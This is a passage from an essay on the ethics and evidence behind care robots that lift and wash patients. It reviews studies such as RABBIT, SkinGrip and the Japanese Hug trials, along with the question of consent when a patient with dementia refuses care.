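They say this choice has limits. An old person in her own home can mostly decide for herself what good care is. But in a nursing home, many people with different duties work together under shared rules, and staff can't and shouldn't always do what an individual resident prefers. Safety is another limit. They give the example of a competent person who asks a lifting robot to release her over the side of a high balcony. We wouldn't want either a robot or a human helper to comply, so this limit has little to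 do with robots.

The argument works best for a patient who can form and express a preference. Many people in care homes have dementia, and a resident who no longer understands what the robot is can't choose between the two descriptions. Somebody who knows her then has to judge what a lift means to her, perhaps from how she reacts when a carer touches her.

Patients can also lose this choice for economic reasons. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that institutions are under economic pressure to replace human work with machines. Once robots are widespread, institutions may use them regardless of what patients want, unless there are social, political and economic safeguards. A care home might promise that a person will lift any resident who asks, but if it has cut its night staff to two, it may not be able to keep that promise at night.

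A patient who asks to be lifted by hand is asking a nurse to risk a back injury, so cost is not the only reason to limit such lifts. British regulations from 1992 require employers to avoid or reduce manual lifting where it could cause injury, which is why British nurses normally use hoists and sliding aids. Given the risk to nurses, a patient probably has a stronger claim to human contact than to being lifted by a person. A care home could provide that contact by having a carer stay with her while a machine lifts her.

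### The urine sample

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think the answer is clearer for some tasks, such as collecting urine from children having chemotherapy so that a laboratory can test it for toxins from the drugs. A nurse who does this may exchange a few words with the child, and she practises being attentive and responsible, but she doesn't need to handle the urine to do any of that. Collecting it can embarrass the child, and it is dangerous for the nurse, because the toxins can pass through skin and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing.

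Van Wynsberghe has proposed a robot for the job, nicknamed the "wee-bot":

1. The robot travels to the child's room by itself and waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there.
2. It enters the bathroom and takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin, without touching the child.
3. It returns to the nurse, who confirms her presence again and learns that it has the sample.
4. The nurse sends the robot to the laboratory, or has it analyse the sample and send the result to the cancer specialist.

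The robot takes over the dangerous part, while the nurse stays in contact with the child and remains responsible for getting the result to the specialist. The design is hypothetical, but it shows how engineers can make a machine that requires a person to be present. Similarly, they could make a lifting robot's arms move only while a nurse holds down a button at the bedside.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe say that lifting, unlike urine collection, can't be physically divided in this way. But lifting machines already divide it to some extent, as RIBA did when it bore the weight while a carer stayed beside the patient. A nurse beside a hoist can still keep the patient company, watch her face and hear her say "not yet". But the nurse no longer feels the patient stiffen or shift, and the patient no longer feels the nurse holding her.

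### Designing a robot around care

In *value-sensitive design*, an approach from computer ethics, designers consider moral and social values from the start of a project. Critics complained that it doesn't establish which values matter. Van Wynsberghe's answer, *care-centred value-sensitive design*, takes its values from care ethics, a tradition that begins with relationships, roles and responsibilities.

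Her framework has five components:

- the context, such as a hospital ward or a private home
- the care practice, such as lifting or bathing
- the people and machines involved
- the type of robot, including whether it assists a carer or replaces one
- the way the moral elements of care appear in that practice.

The moral elements come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages and matches each with an element for evaluating it, as van Wynsberghe explains in a 2016 paper on service robots. The table shows how the stages and elements apply to the frightened patient.

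| Element | Stage of care | Nurse operating a hoist | Robot lifting unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Recognising a need | She sees the stiff shoulders and hears "not yet" | It detects only what its sensors and software cover |
| Responsibility | Taking responsibility for meeting the need | She decides whether to lift, and answers for it | Whoever set the rules answers for it from elsewhere |
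| Competence | Doing the physical work | She fits the sling properly and the hoist bears the weight | It has to manage the whole lift, including any surprises |
| Reciprocity | Finding out how well the care met the need | The patient winces or relaxes, and the nurse adjusts | The patient may respond, but no person is there to adjust |

A robot has the best chance of matching a nurse on competence. It might even do better on part of attentiveness, since a pressure sensor could register a load on a sore shoulder before a tired nurse noticed it. But Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe good care, in this tradition, as the work of a moral agent who can take responsibility, and van Wynsberghe doubts that a robot can be one. If it cannot, a lift that a robot performed unattended would fall short of good care, however smoothly it went, unless a person took responsibility for it.

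A patient who wants to get up without another person's help could object that this standard ignores her preference. She doesn't want reciprocity from a lifting robot any more than from a stairlift. The 2015 paper partly accommodates this objection by making room for a patient's self-determination, which care ethicists have tended to play down. The four elements are useful for listing what an unattended robot would leave out, but it doesn't follow that every patient needs all of it in every lift.

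Van Wynsberghe also wants designers to consider how a robot affects carers over time. A nurse who rarely handles patients may become worse at reading their bodies, and this wouldn't show up in an evaluation of any single lift.

Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, lists six steps in the method. The design team describes the practice without the robot and analyses its values. It then describes the robot, analyses the practice with the robot in it, compares the two analyses and makes recommendations. Landuyt, who worked with a robotics company for his engineering thesis at Delft, objects that the method jumps from describing a robot to evaluating it. Engineers do most of their work between those steps, and settle many of the questions that matter to patients then. A standard route planner, for example, favours short travel times unless someone changes what it minimises.

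Engineers can define safety with a number, such as a minimum distance of half a metre, but Landuyt points out that dignity and attentiveness have no such definition. He interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups understood the care values differently. In a later evaluation, 20 people, including care receivers, judged the same robot behaviour differently depending on the care setting. His robot only drove along corridors and never touched anyone. The problem would probably be harder for a lifting robot, because the right pressure on a patient's back depends on her body and on what she is used to.

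### The Hug in a Japanese care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran a large Japanese care-robot project, then seven months in a care home he calls Sakura. There he watched care workers test the Hug, the same lifting aid that RHP Friends pushes, along with a robotic seal and a small humanoid.

Although more than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, they rejected the Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. They wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move residents by machine, "like a piece of luggage", as one put it. At Sakura, lifting was part of a style of care in which staff used touch and joking to put residents and themselves at ease.

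The carers' objection supports the practice-oriented description, and it comes from people whose own backs bore the strain of lifting. But it shows only what lifting meant to the staff, and residents might have felt differently. A resident who hated troubling the carers might have preferred the machine. Under Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's approach, a carer's view that the Hug is disrespectful doesn't settle the matter for that resident.

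Wright also found that the robots created work. Staff had to move, clean, store and update them, which left less time to talk to residents and build relationships with them. He uses the term "algorithmic care" for the idea that care is a series of separate physical and verbal tasks that a machine could carry out one by one. The home's director eventually decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour. The staff weren't against technology in general, since they kept records on iPads and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners.

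Sakura is one care home, so it can't represent Japan as a whole, and its staff were still new to the Hug. In another Japanese facility, which had used the Hug for more than two years, researchers reported that carers had lower heart rates during transfers with the machine and communicated more with the people they were moving. It may take carers months to stop watching the machine and look at the resident. The long-term users may also have liked the Hug from the start, because a home that disliked it would have stopped using it.

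In MIT Technology Review (2023), Wright cites a survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, of which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019. He adds that there is some evidence of homes using robots briefly and then locking them in a cupboard. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, tests Wright's book against some of the stronger technical counter-arguments and still supports its key claims. He also describes exceptions, in which roboticists in Japan and elsewhere did pay attention to care workers and the people they look after.

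### Robots and staffing

In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used 2017 data from 857 Japanese nursing homes to examine whether robots were replacing carers, which would mean the warning about cost pressure was already coming true. About 26% of the homes had some kind of robot. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed, were the most common, at 14.9%. Only 7.7% had transfer aids, and more of those homes had aids worn by a carer than aids that stand on the floor.

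Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes that bought robots were different to begin with. They were slightly larger, for example, and more likely to have a human resources manager. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. Some prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and each planned to subsidise a different number. Homes in prefectures with bigger plans were more likely to have robots. If the plans affected staffing only through the robots, the staffing differences associated with the plans can be attributed to the robots.

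By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. The whole increase came from non-regular staff, who have contract or part-time jobs with fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff, although the fall in actual turnover was not statistically significant.

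These effects are surprisingly large. The simple comparison showed only 3 to 8% more staff in homes with robots. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring are more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in that comparison. That's plausible, but a doubling is a lot to attribute to machines that mostly watched for residents getting out of bed. The data also count people rather than hours, so twice as many part-timers may not mean twice as much help at the bedside.

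So there is little sign here that homes use robots to cut staff. A smaller concern is that trust grows more easily when the same carer comes back each morning, which may be harder to arrange in a home that relies more on part-time and temporary staff. In an earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They considered this consistent with a lighter burden of care, though the nurses might not have welcomed it.

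In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed homes over time and recorded which tasks the robots did. As robots took on more of a task, care workers shifted their effort towards what the economists call "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying or sitting too long in one position.

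That seems to contradict Wright, who saw robots draw staff away from residents. The type of robot probably explains much of the difference. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that monitoring robots, which stay by the bed and need little handling, had the strongest link with employment and retention. A carer has to fetch a Hug, position it, help the resident onto it and put it away. We can therefore learn little about lifting machines from results for care robots in general.

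In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing-home managers about robots, and 87.6% agreed that non-wearable transfer robots reduce the physical burden on workers. But managers can see this benefit without knowing whether workers want to use the robots, and the workers at Sakura did not want to use theirs.

### Dignity and the fear of being dropped

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 of them living in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile, about four kinds of robot. Each participant watched short videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking, then rated them on seven-point scales and answered open questions. The robot used as the example of helping patients into bed was ROBEAR, whose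 project had ended eleven years earlier.

Participants often said that robots for bed transfers and mobility could protect a patient's dignity, because she would feel less exposed and dependent in front of other people. The staff at Sakura thought nearly the opposite, and some participants agreed with them. One wrote that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine moved them. Many also worried that a bed-transfer robot could malfunction and hurt or drop someone. A participant who was otherwise positive pointed out that staff would still have to watch the robot, which could take up time on a busy ward. Another asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible for an accident.

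The bed-transfer robot still received high ratings on the ethical scale, averaging 5.82 among the American participants and 6.15 among the others. It scored about a third of a point lower than the mobility robot and less than a fifth of a point lower than the delivery robot, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the robot that monitored vital signs. Londoño and colleagues describe the differences as small and note that participants were judging hypothetical scenarios.

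Their results suggest that dignity and safety can conflict. A patient who doesn't want a nurse to see her half dressed may prefer to be alone with the robot, but the robot is most dangerous when nobody is there to stop it. A hospital could reduce the conflict by covering the patient properly before the lift and having the nurse stand where they can see her face and reach the stop button.

### ALTA and the "non-clinical" transfer

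Some hospitals already use a robotic machine for a simpler kind of transfer. Able Innovations (2026) makes the ALTA Platform, which moves patients sideways from one flat surface to another, for example from a bed to a scanner table. The company launched it in Canada and announced in March 2026 that Lahey Hospital & Medical Center in Massachusetts had become the first American hospital to use it. The company says that one staff member can do the transfer safely, and that the machine reduces the risk of injury to staff and improves patients' comfort and dignity. Its press release gives no injury rates or patient ratings to support these claims.

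A sideways transfer is easier for a machine than AIREC's lift. The patient stays lying down, so there is no wheelchair seat to aim for and less chance of a long fall. Some of these patients are leaving an operating theatre under anaesthetic and can't make eye contact. For them, the goal-directed description covers most of the transfer, though a nurse still has to watch their breathing and keep their tubes in place.

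A patient who is awake on her way to a scan may be in pain or afraid of what it will find. Able Innovations describes patient transfer as a "non-clinical" task that staff can hand over to its machine, ALTA, so that they have more time for clinical decisions and direct contact with patients. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would dispute the label, because a carer can assess a patient's condition and earn her trust during the move. This is still possible with ALTA, because a member of staff stays in the room and may have more attention for the patient when there is no weight to pull. But the machine also frees the colleagues who used to help, and the hospital decides whether they spend that time with patients or whether to schedule fewer staff.

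## Robots that wash patients

A patient can stay clothed while a robot lifts her, but to wash her, a carer has to uncover her, at least one part at a time, and touch her bare skin for several minutes. *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) calls personal hygiene one of the most sensitive and intimate subjects in Western culture, and says that people who depend on relatives or home-care workers for it often feel ashamed and helpless. *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2022) cites repeated findings that bathing is among the first daily tasks adults need help with, so many people will end up in this position.

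A washing robot doesn't bear the patient's weight, so it can't drop her, and its arm can be much weaker than a lifting robot's. The more likely harms are water that scalds or chills her and a cloth that drags on fragile skin. Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) also warn in *RABBIT* that soap or water left on the skin can irritate it, raise the risk of inflammation and help microbes grow.

Most washing robots also need to point a camera at the undressed patient to find the body. A nurse sees the patient undressed too, but a camera can leave a recording.

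### Early attempts

Georgia Tech's Cody was one of the first attempts at a robot that washes patients. King, Chen and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Towards an assistive robot that autonomously performs bed baths for patient hygiene*. An operator selected an area on a computer image of the person's body, and Cody wiped that area by itself, using an arm that yielded under pressure. It was tested on one person, wiping one-inch squares of coloured debris off the upper arm, forearm, thigh and shin. It removed more than 96% of the debris and pressed with less than 3 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 300 g object. The trial involved no soaping, rinsing or drying. Cody was supervised on the four-step scale of autonomy.

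Liu and colleagues' robot weighs 63 g and crawls along the body on a soft silicone track, pulling a loop of cloth with it. It removed about 94% of the coloured powder from an experimenter's forearm and 93% from a mannequin's chest and back. They didn't study whether patients would find it less intimidating than a large arm swinging over the bed, or would hate having something crawl on them.

### A bed bath with RABBIT

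Cornell University's RABBIT is a robot arm with a camera above the bed. Its builders believe it is the first autonomous system to do all three parts of a bed bath: washing with soap, rinsing and drying. So far it has done them only on the forearm.

The person lies on her back under the overhead camera, which measures distance as well as colour. Software estimates where her joints are, and the arm moves its washing tool over the forearm. Cameras on the arm then take a colour close-up and a thermal one. A neural network labels each part of the image as background, dry skin, water or soap.

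Foam is easy to see on skin, but a thin film of water barely shows up in an ordinary photograph. It shows up in a thermal image if the water and the skin differ in temperature. To train the network, Madan and colleagues photographed people's arms and a mannequin's arm. They painted the mannequin's arm in six skin tones, warmed it with an electric blanket and sometimes glued hair to it. They scored each network by dividing the area where its labels matched a person's by the total area that either had marked. A network that used only colour scored 75% on water. A different network that also used heat scored 79%, and training it on coarse thermal images before sharp ones raised its score to 89%.

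The water in these images was at room temperature, about 20°C, while the mannequin's arm was at nearly 37°C. The difference helps the robot detect the water, but few patients would want to be washed with water that cold. Warm water close to skin temperature would probably be much harder for the network to detect. A nurse can test the water by hand and ask the patient whether it's too hot.

Each stage of the bath has its own stroke, which the team took from professional guidance and checked with occupational therapists:

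- **Washing:** the tool runs up and down the dry skin in one continuous path. Carers recommend long, firm strokes because they help blood flow back towards the heart.
- **Rinsing:** the tool moves along the forearm in straight lines, always in the same direction. Its front edge collects soap while its back edge squeezes water onto the skin.
- **Drying:** the tool pats the wet areas and lifts between pats, since rubbing can damage the skin of people who spend long periods in a bed or wheelchair.

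An arm is curved and soft, so the robot can't just follow a planned path. Once the tool touches skin, the controller gives the desired force priority over the planned height. If the arm is higher than expected, the tool rides over it instead of pressing down to the planned height. The force sensors can be noisy, so the team also designed Scrubby, a tool that gives way mechanically. It has two plates joined by four weak springs, with soft sponges underneath, and the lower plate tilts to fit the arm.

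Twelve people tried RABBIT. Eleven were young adults without mobility limitations, whose average age was 24. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. On a five-point scale, the full bath averaged 4.83 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. The researchers had shown everyone the washing movement beforehand and reduced the force if someone found it uncomfortable, which may partly explain the high ratings. These precautions are also a good way to treat people, and a hospital could adopt them.

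The participant with multiple sclerosis lay with the palm facing down, a posture the team hadn't prepared for, but RABBIT handled it. The participant's main discomfort came from soap and water that the robot left under the arm. The people who most need a robot like this can't turn their wrist over and wipe it off themselves, so a patch that the robot misses stays wet until somebody comes.

### Getting to the underside

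Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2024), in *SkinGrip*, dealt with the underside by building two soft fingers that curl round an arm or leg, with a washcloth wrapped over them. Metal pads in the fingers measure *capacitance*, the ability to hold an electric charge, which rises as a body comes closer. Ten times a second, the robot compares these readings with the ones it wants and adjusts the fingers:

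new finger position = old position + gain × (wanted reading − measured reading)

As the robot slides the cloth along the limb at 4 cm a second, its fingers tighten if the contact is too light. The gain sets how strongly the robot reacts. The researchers set the target readings separately for each participant, at the point where the person said the fingers touched all the way round and felt comfortable.

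Finding the skin this way is also more private than using a camera, because the robot works from the pads' capacitance readings, which contain no images of the person's body. The researchers filmed their trials to measure the results, but the robot doesn't use the video.

Twelve able-bodied adults took part in 96 trials. In each trial, the team put three rings of shaving cream on a limb, and the robot wiped from wrist to shoulder or from ankle to knee. Half the trials used SkinGrip and half used a flat, rigid tool modelled on earlier research.

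| | SkinGrip | Flat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passes along the limb | 2 | 3 |
| Cream removed from arms | 88.8% | 63.4% |
| Cream removed from legs | 81.4% | 55.4% |
| Participants who preferred it | 12 | 0 |

The flat tool did worst on the underside of the limb, where it removed only 39% of the cream from arms and 35% from legs. SkinGrip's advantage is clear, but the test was easier than a bath. The limb rested in a holder above the mattress, so a patient who couldn't raise her leg would need someone to place it in the holder. The removed shaving cream showed where the cloth had wiped, but the test didn't measure whether a wet, soapy leg would end up clean and dry.

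A carer often holds up the patient's arm with one hand and washes it with the other. In *Manip4Care*, Koh and Qureshi (2025) simulated this with two robot arms. One grips the patient's arm and moves it, while the other wipes the parts it can reach. The software then picks a new position for the patient's arm that exposes skin the robot hasn't wiped yet. With the patient's arm kept still, the robot covered an average of 5% of its target points, partly because in many trials it couldn't reach any. Moving the patient's arm raised this to 50%. A slower way of choosing positions reached 56% but took nearly 12 minutes per trial, compared with a little over two.

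A robot that moves someone's arm could force a stiff shoulder too far. Koh and Qureshi therefore programmed limits for each joint and repeated the tests with the narrower ranges typical of older people. On average, the robot hardly exceeded these limits. In the worst case, the shoulder of a seated simulated patient in the 60 to 79 age group rotated about 28 degrees too far. One such movement could injure a real patient, even if it barely changes an average over 100 trials.

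The simulation also treated the patient as passive, with rigid limbs and no soft skin. In the only physical test, the robot moved a mannequin's arm but did no washing.

### Copying a clinician's hands

Engineers had mostly based their idea of a good wash on written guidelines or on how much debris a robot removed. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians with experience of assisted bathing as they wiped six able-bodied volunteers, aged 22 to 31, who sat on a stool. Each glove had 65 pressure sensors, and 20 cameras tracked the clinicians' hands and the volunteers' bodies.

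When clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the volunteer. Gentle wiping was sometimes too light for the gloves to detect. The volunteers also moved a great deal, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the washing pushed them. A robot with a single wiping arm lacks the steadying hand, and the frightened patient might care more about that hand on her shoulder than about the cloth.

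The team then used the recordings to make a soft robotic hand wash a mannequin's back. When the robot replayed the movement without feedback, it pressed too hard and shook the mannequin. A second version used a sensor glove to correct its position until the total pressure matched the clinician's. This was much gentler, although the pressure still fell on different parts of the hand. Sometimes friction curled the robot's fingers under, which kept the total too low, so the controller pushed harder into the mannequin. Like AIREC's early reward for getting close to the wheelchair, the total pressure left out something a nurse would notice at once, in this case the curled fingers. The researchers added a time limit after which the robot stopped correcting its position.

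The robot also worked at one-twentieth of the clinician's speed. An average recording lasted 17 seconds, so the robot would take more than five minutes to repeat it, while the patient sat with a bare, damp back. Lakshmipathy and colleagues say their system isn't ready for people, mainly because no existing method can track a moving body fast enough.

### Where people accept a robot's touch

Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, asked 98 adults where on the body they would accept a robot's touch. The participants' average age was 58, and half reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated home-help robot and marked on an outline of the body where it could touch them to give practical help, respond to an emergency or show sympathy. Overall, they chose the arms and hands most. They also favoured the back for practical help, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals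 for any purpose.

The researchers used the answers to set limits on how hard a robot may press. A robot that reaches across a patient to wash her far arm may lean on her stomach, and it can't always ease the pressure in one place without increasing it somewhere else. PrioriTouch ranks the body parts so that the robot protects the most important ones first. Each part also has its own limit:

force limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this part ÷ how often they chose the most popular part)

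Suppose pressure on a body part starts to hurt at 100 newtons, and people chose that part half as often as the most popular one. The robot's limit there would be 35 newtons. Setting the limit this way treats reluctance as a reason for a lighter touch. That makes sense for a sore stomach, but a patient who doesn't want a robot near her thighs would object to even a light touch there.

During the wash, the patient can tell the robot what feels wrong. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software interprets this as a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. The robot backs away and practises on a simulated copy of her, for just under a minute on average, before it resumes washing. It recognises only requests for a large or small increase or decrease in force, so it has no category for a request to wait, such as "not yet".

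Eight people with no visible mobility limitations tried the system, which wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven preferred it to a simpler method. They rated its comfort at 4.82 out of 5 but its cleaning at only 3.06.

The robots have stayed almost entirely on the parts of the body that people mind least:

| System | Who the robot wiped | Where | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cody | One person | Patches on the arm and leg | Coloured debris |
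| Wearable robot | An experimenter and a mannequin | Forearm; the mannequin's chest and back | Coloured powder |
| RABBIT | 11 people without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis | Forearm | Soap and water |
| SkinGrip | 12 able-bodied people | Arm and lower leg | Shaving cream |
| PrioriTouch | Eight people with no visible mobility limitations | Arm and leg | Ground coffee |
| Manip4Care | A simulated patient | Arm | Nothing physical |
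| Lakshmipathy and colleagues | A mannequin | Back | Nothing measured |

None of these robots washed a living person's face, hands, chest, back, buttocks or genitals. Even the clinicians' recordings leave out the chest and pelvis, because the ethics board restricted them, and the hands, because the equipment couldn't track them well enough. Ethics boards have good reason to keep experimental robots away from people's groins, but without such tests, high comfort ratings for a forearm are very weak evidence of how people would feel during an intimate wash.

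### What the patient thinks the touch is for

In *Touched by a robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues used Cody to test how people react to a robot's touch. Cody touched and wiped the forearms of 56 people. It told one group that it was cleaning their skin and the other that it was comforting them. In each group, it warned some people before touching them and not others. The robot's movement was the same in all four conditions.

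On average, people responded positively in every group, but significantly more favourably when Cody said it was cleaning. The wiping was the same in every group, so the stated purpose made the difference. This suggests that patients may accept a robot more readily when it is there to wash them than when it is there to comfort them, at least on the forearm. Giving a bathing robot a soothing manner could make it less welcome.

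People also tended to respond better when Cody gave no warning, although this result was inconclusive. Even if it were confirmed, it would be a poor reason to drop the warning. When a nurse says "I'm going to wash your arm now", the patient gets a chance to object, and she may want that chance even if the announcement makes her tense up.

### The I-SUPPORT shower

The European project I-SUPPORT designed a robotic shower for people who want to wash without a carer. A motorised chair helps the user to sit down and stand up. A soft robotic arm showers the user, and pressure sensors detect when something touches the user's body. The user controls the system by speaking, gesturing or using a remote control, whereas the carer steered RIBA-II, which didn't treat the patient's pushes as commands.

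Liu and colleagues describe the project's washing system as vision-based, so a user who chose the shower to avoid being seen might still have a camera facing her.

Klein and Schlömer held four focus groups about the shower with 14 older people, some of them living in a nursing home, and nine professional carers. There was no working shower to try yet, so participants saw a computer image and a non-functional model. In three of the groups they put stickers on the ethical issues that mattered most to them:

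| Issue | Stickers from 11 older people | Stickers from nine carers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 9 | 8 |
| How users see themselves | 7 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 |
| Care | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 |

Self-determination meant things like showering whenever and for as long as they wanted. The carers gave justice a high score because they wanted the shower to be available to everyone who needed it, including people who couldn't pay. They also feared that employers would use the shower to save on staff.

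The stickers only roughly show what people thought. Older participants gave safety only three stickers, but in discussion they treated it as essential. Carers gave care one sticker, then talked at length about what a robot would leave out of it. Klein and Schlömer acknowledge that the issue names weren't everyday language and that the facilitators felt the meanings of the names blurred as the sessions went on. The three-hour sessions also tired some participants.

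The carers said they talk with patients while helping them shower, and for some patients the carer is the only person they meet that day. They encourage patients to do what they still can, such as washing their own faces. They also look at the patient's skin, so they can catch a pressure sore early. A patient who showers alone with a machine gains privacy but loses this regular check. A camera could perhaps do the check, but then the machine would have to examine her naked body.

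Werner and colleagues later tested the bathing robot with older adults. In a 2020 study, they trained people in the gestures to improve the interaction, which suggests that the gestures didn't come naturally to everyone. A 2022 study compared ways of operating the robot by how well each worked and how satisfied users were.

### Two views of dignity in the bathroom

Some of the older people in the I-SUPPORT groups said they would rather use the machine than have a carer wash them, because washing is so intimate. Klein and Schlömer were surprised by how positive the participants were. Similarly, participants in a survey by Londoño and colleagues often said a bed-transfer robot would leave a patient less exposed. On this view, patients are embarrassed because another person sees and touches them, and a machine doing the same would not embarrass them.

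Other older people in the same focus groups wanted a human being to help them and valued talking during the shower. One carer accepted the shower as an aid but said that without the relationship the activity was no longer care. Friends in home care had told this carer that clients would sometimes rather chat for five minutes than have their backs washed. The care workers at Sakura feared that moving residents by machine treated them like luggage, and a person whose bare arm is turned over by a robot to reach the other side could easily feel treated that way too.

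Klein and Schlömer don't say how many people held each view, and the groups were too small for the counts to mean much. All the participants were also imagining a machine they had never used. But the groups do show that older people disagree among themselves, which supports leaving the choice to each patient.

The older people who liked the idea of a robotic shower were thinking of one they would operate themselves, and one carer insisted that the user must control the machine. A patient who turns the water on and off and points it where she wants is washing herself with an elaborate tool. That is different from lying still while an arm works its way up her leg, even if she is alone in the room in both cases. Approval of the I-SUPPORT shower therefore doesn't show that people would welcome a robotic bed bath, and people who need bed baths often can't work the controls.

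The robots' abilities also don't match where patients are likely to want them used. Hardly anyone needs privacy to have a forearm washed. A patient who prefers a machine because she is embarrassed probably wants it for her groin and buttocks, and may be happy for a nurse to wash her arms and back while they talk. Toilets with a built-in water jet already wash the most private parts of the body, and their users don't usually feel handled. A patient who can still use one hand might be better off with a warm cloth and a few minutes behind a curtain than with any robot.

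A care home could offer such a mixture to a patient who wants a wash. A nurse would help her undress, check her skin, and ask which parts of her body she wants to wash herself and which she wants a person or a machine to wash. The nurse could then wait on the other side of the curtain, close enough to hear her.

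## When a patient refuses care from a robot

A patient who can tell a nurse which parts of her body she wants to wash herself has already made most of the decisions about her bath, but some patients can't do this. For example, a man with advanced dementia has wet his bed overnight in a care home, and his skin is getting sore. A carer brings warm water, wishes him good morning and turns back the blanket, and he pushes her hand away.

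His reaction is common. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which 20% to 40% of residents with dementia hit, kicked, screamed or behaved similarly during a bath. Many residents stayed upset for hours afterwards.

### Consent, capacity and assent

*Consent* is free agreement to something, with an understanding of what it involves. *Capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether someone can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The man may be able to choose his breakfast but not decide about surgery, and he may think more clearly at eleven in the morning than at seven. An unwise refusal doesn't prove that he lacks capacity.

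If he has capacity, the people looking after him must respect his refusal, even if his skin gets worse. If he lacks it, they must act in his best interests, which includes considering his wishes and feelings and whether a less restrictive option would work.

He can still *assent*, or go along with the wash willingly, perhaps by holding out an arm. He can also dissent, as he does when he pushes the carer's hand away. Because he lacks capacity, his dissent may not be legally decisive, but it is evidence that he is in pain, is frightened or simply doesn't want a wash. The carer needs a much stronger reason to continue than if he had held out his arm.

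### What a human carer does

In *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025) used 71 sources and 15 interviews to work out why people with dementia accept or refuse personal care. A person may refuse by moving away, clamping their jaw, stiffening or becoming angry. They may do so because they don't recognise the carer or understand what the carer wants, because they are thirsty or in pain, or because the carer moved too quickly.

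Following their advice, the carer stops and takes her hand away. She approaches from the front, tells him who she is and asks if he minds her washing his hands. She may give him the flannel to hold. If he seems in pain, she deals with that first. If he still isn't ready, she covers him and comes back later, or asks a colleague he knows better to try. She can also change the method, for example by offering a quick wash in bed instead of a shower. Before each step she tells him what she is about to do, so he can go along with it or refuse.

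Backhouse and colleagues conclude that these strategies work mainly by helping the person trust the carer and feel safe. This is plausible, but only four of their sources dealt specifically with showering or bathing, and only one of the people they interviewed had dementia. The interviewees disagreed about how much choice to offer. One husband said he had to make the decisions himself, while a care home worker thought staff could give people some control at any stage of dementia.

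One case suggests that a carer's approach can affect how much a patient resists care. *Reduction of Behavioral Psychological Symptoms of Dementia by Multimodal Comprehensive Care* describes a 93-year-old woman with advanced dementia who screamed and fought when hospital nurses changed her nappy. With the usual approach, the change took six minutes and she was aggressive for about a quarter of that time. With Humanitude, a care method that uses more eye contact, speech and touch, it took just over two minutes and she wasn't aggressive. She was also receiving treatment for abscesses, so she may have been in less pain the second time.

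### The trial of showers and towel baths

Sloane and colleagues (2004) tested changes like these in a randomised trial in nine nursing facilities in Oregon and six in North Carolina, according to the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. One group of residents received usual care, another had person-centred showers, which carers adapted to the resident's preferences and comfort, and a third had towel baths. In a towel bath, the carer covers the person with a large, warm, wet towel containing no-rinse soap, then washes and massages them through it, according to *Bathing Techniques*, from the Bathing Without Battle training programme, which grew out of this research.

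Gozalo and colleagues filmed the baths and rated the residents' behaviour afterwards. They report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showers and 60% with towel baths, compared with a statistically insignificant 7% in the control group.

In absolute terms, either method led to about one fewer aggressive act every 15 minutes, according to NICE's *Dementia* (2017), a review by the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Residents' discomfort also fell, more with the towel bath than with the shower. The share of bath time that residents spent agitated or aggressive fell by 9 percentage points with showers and 11 with towel baths, but neither these reductions nor the drop in hitting, biting, kicking, throwing and spitting were statistically significant. Each group had only 24 or 25 residents, and NICE rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because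 it had no information on dropouts.

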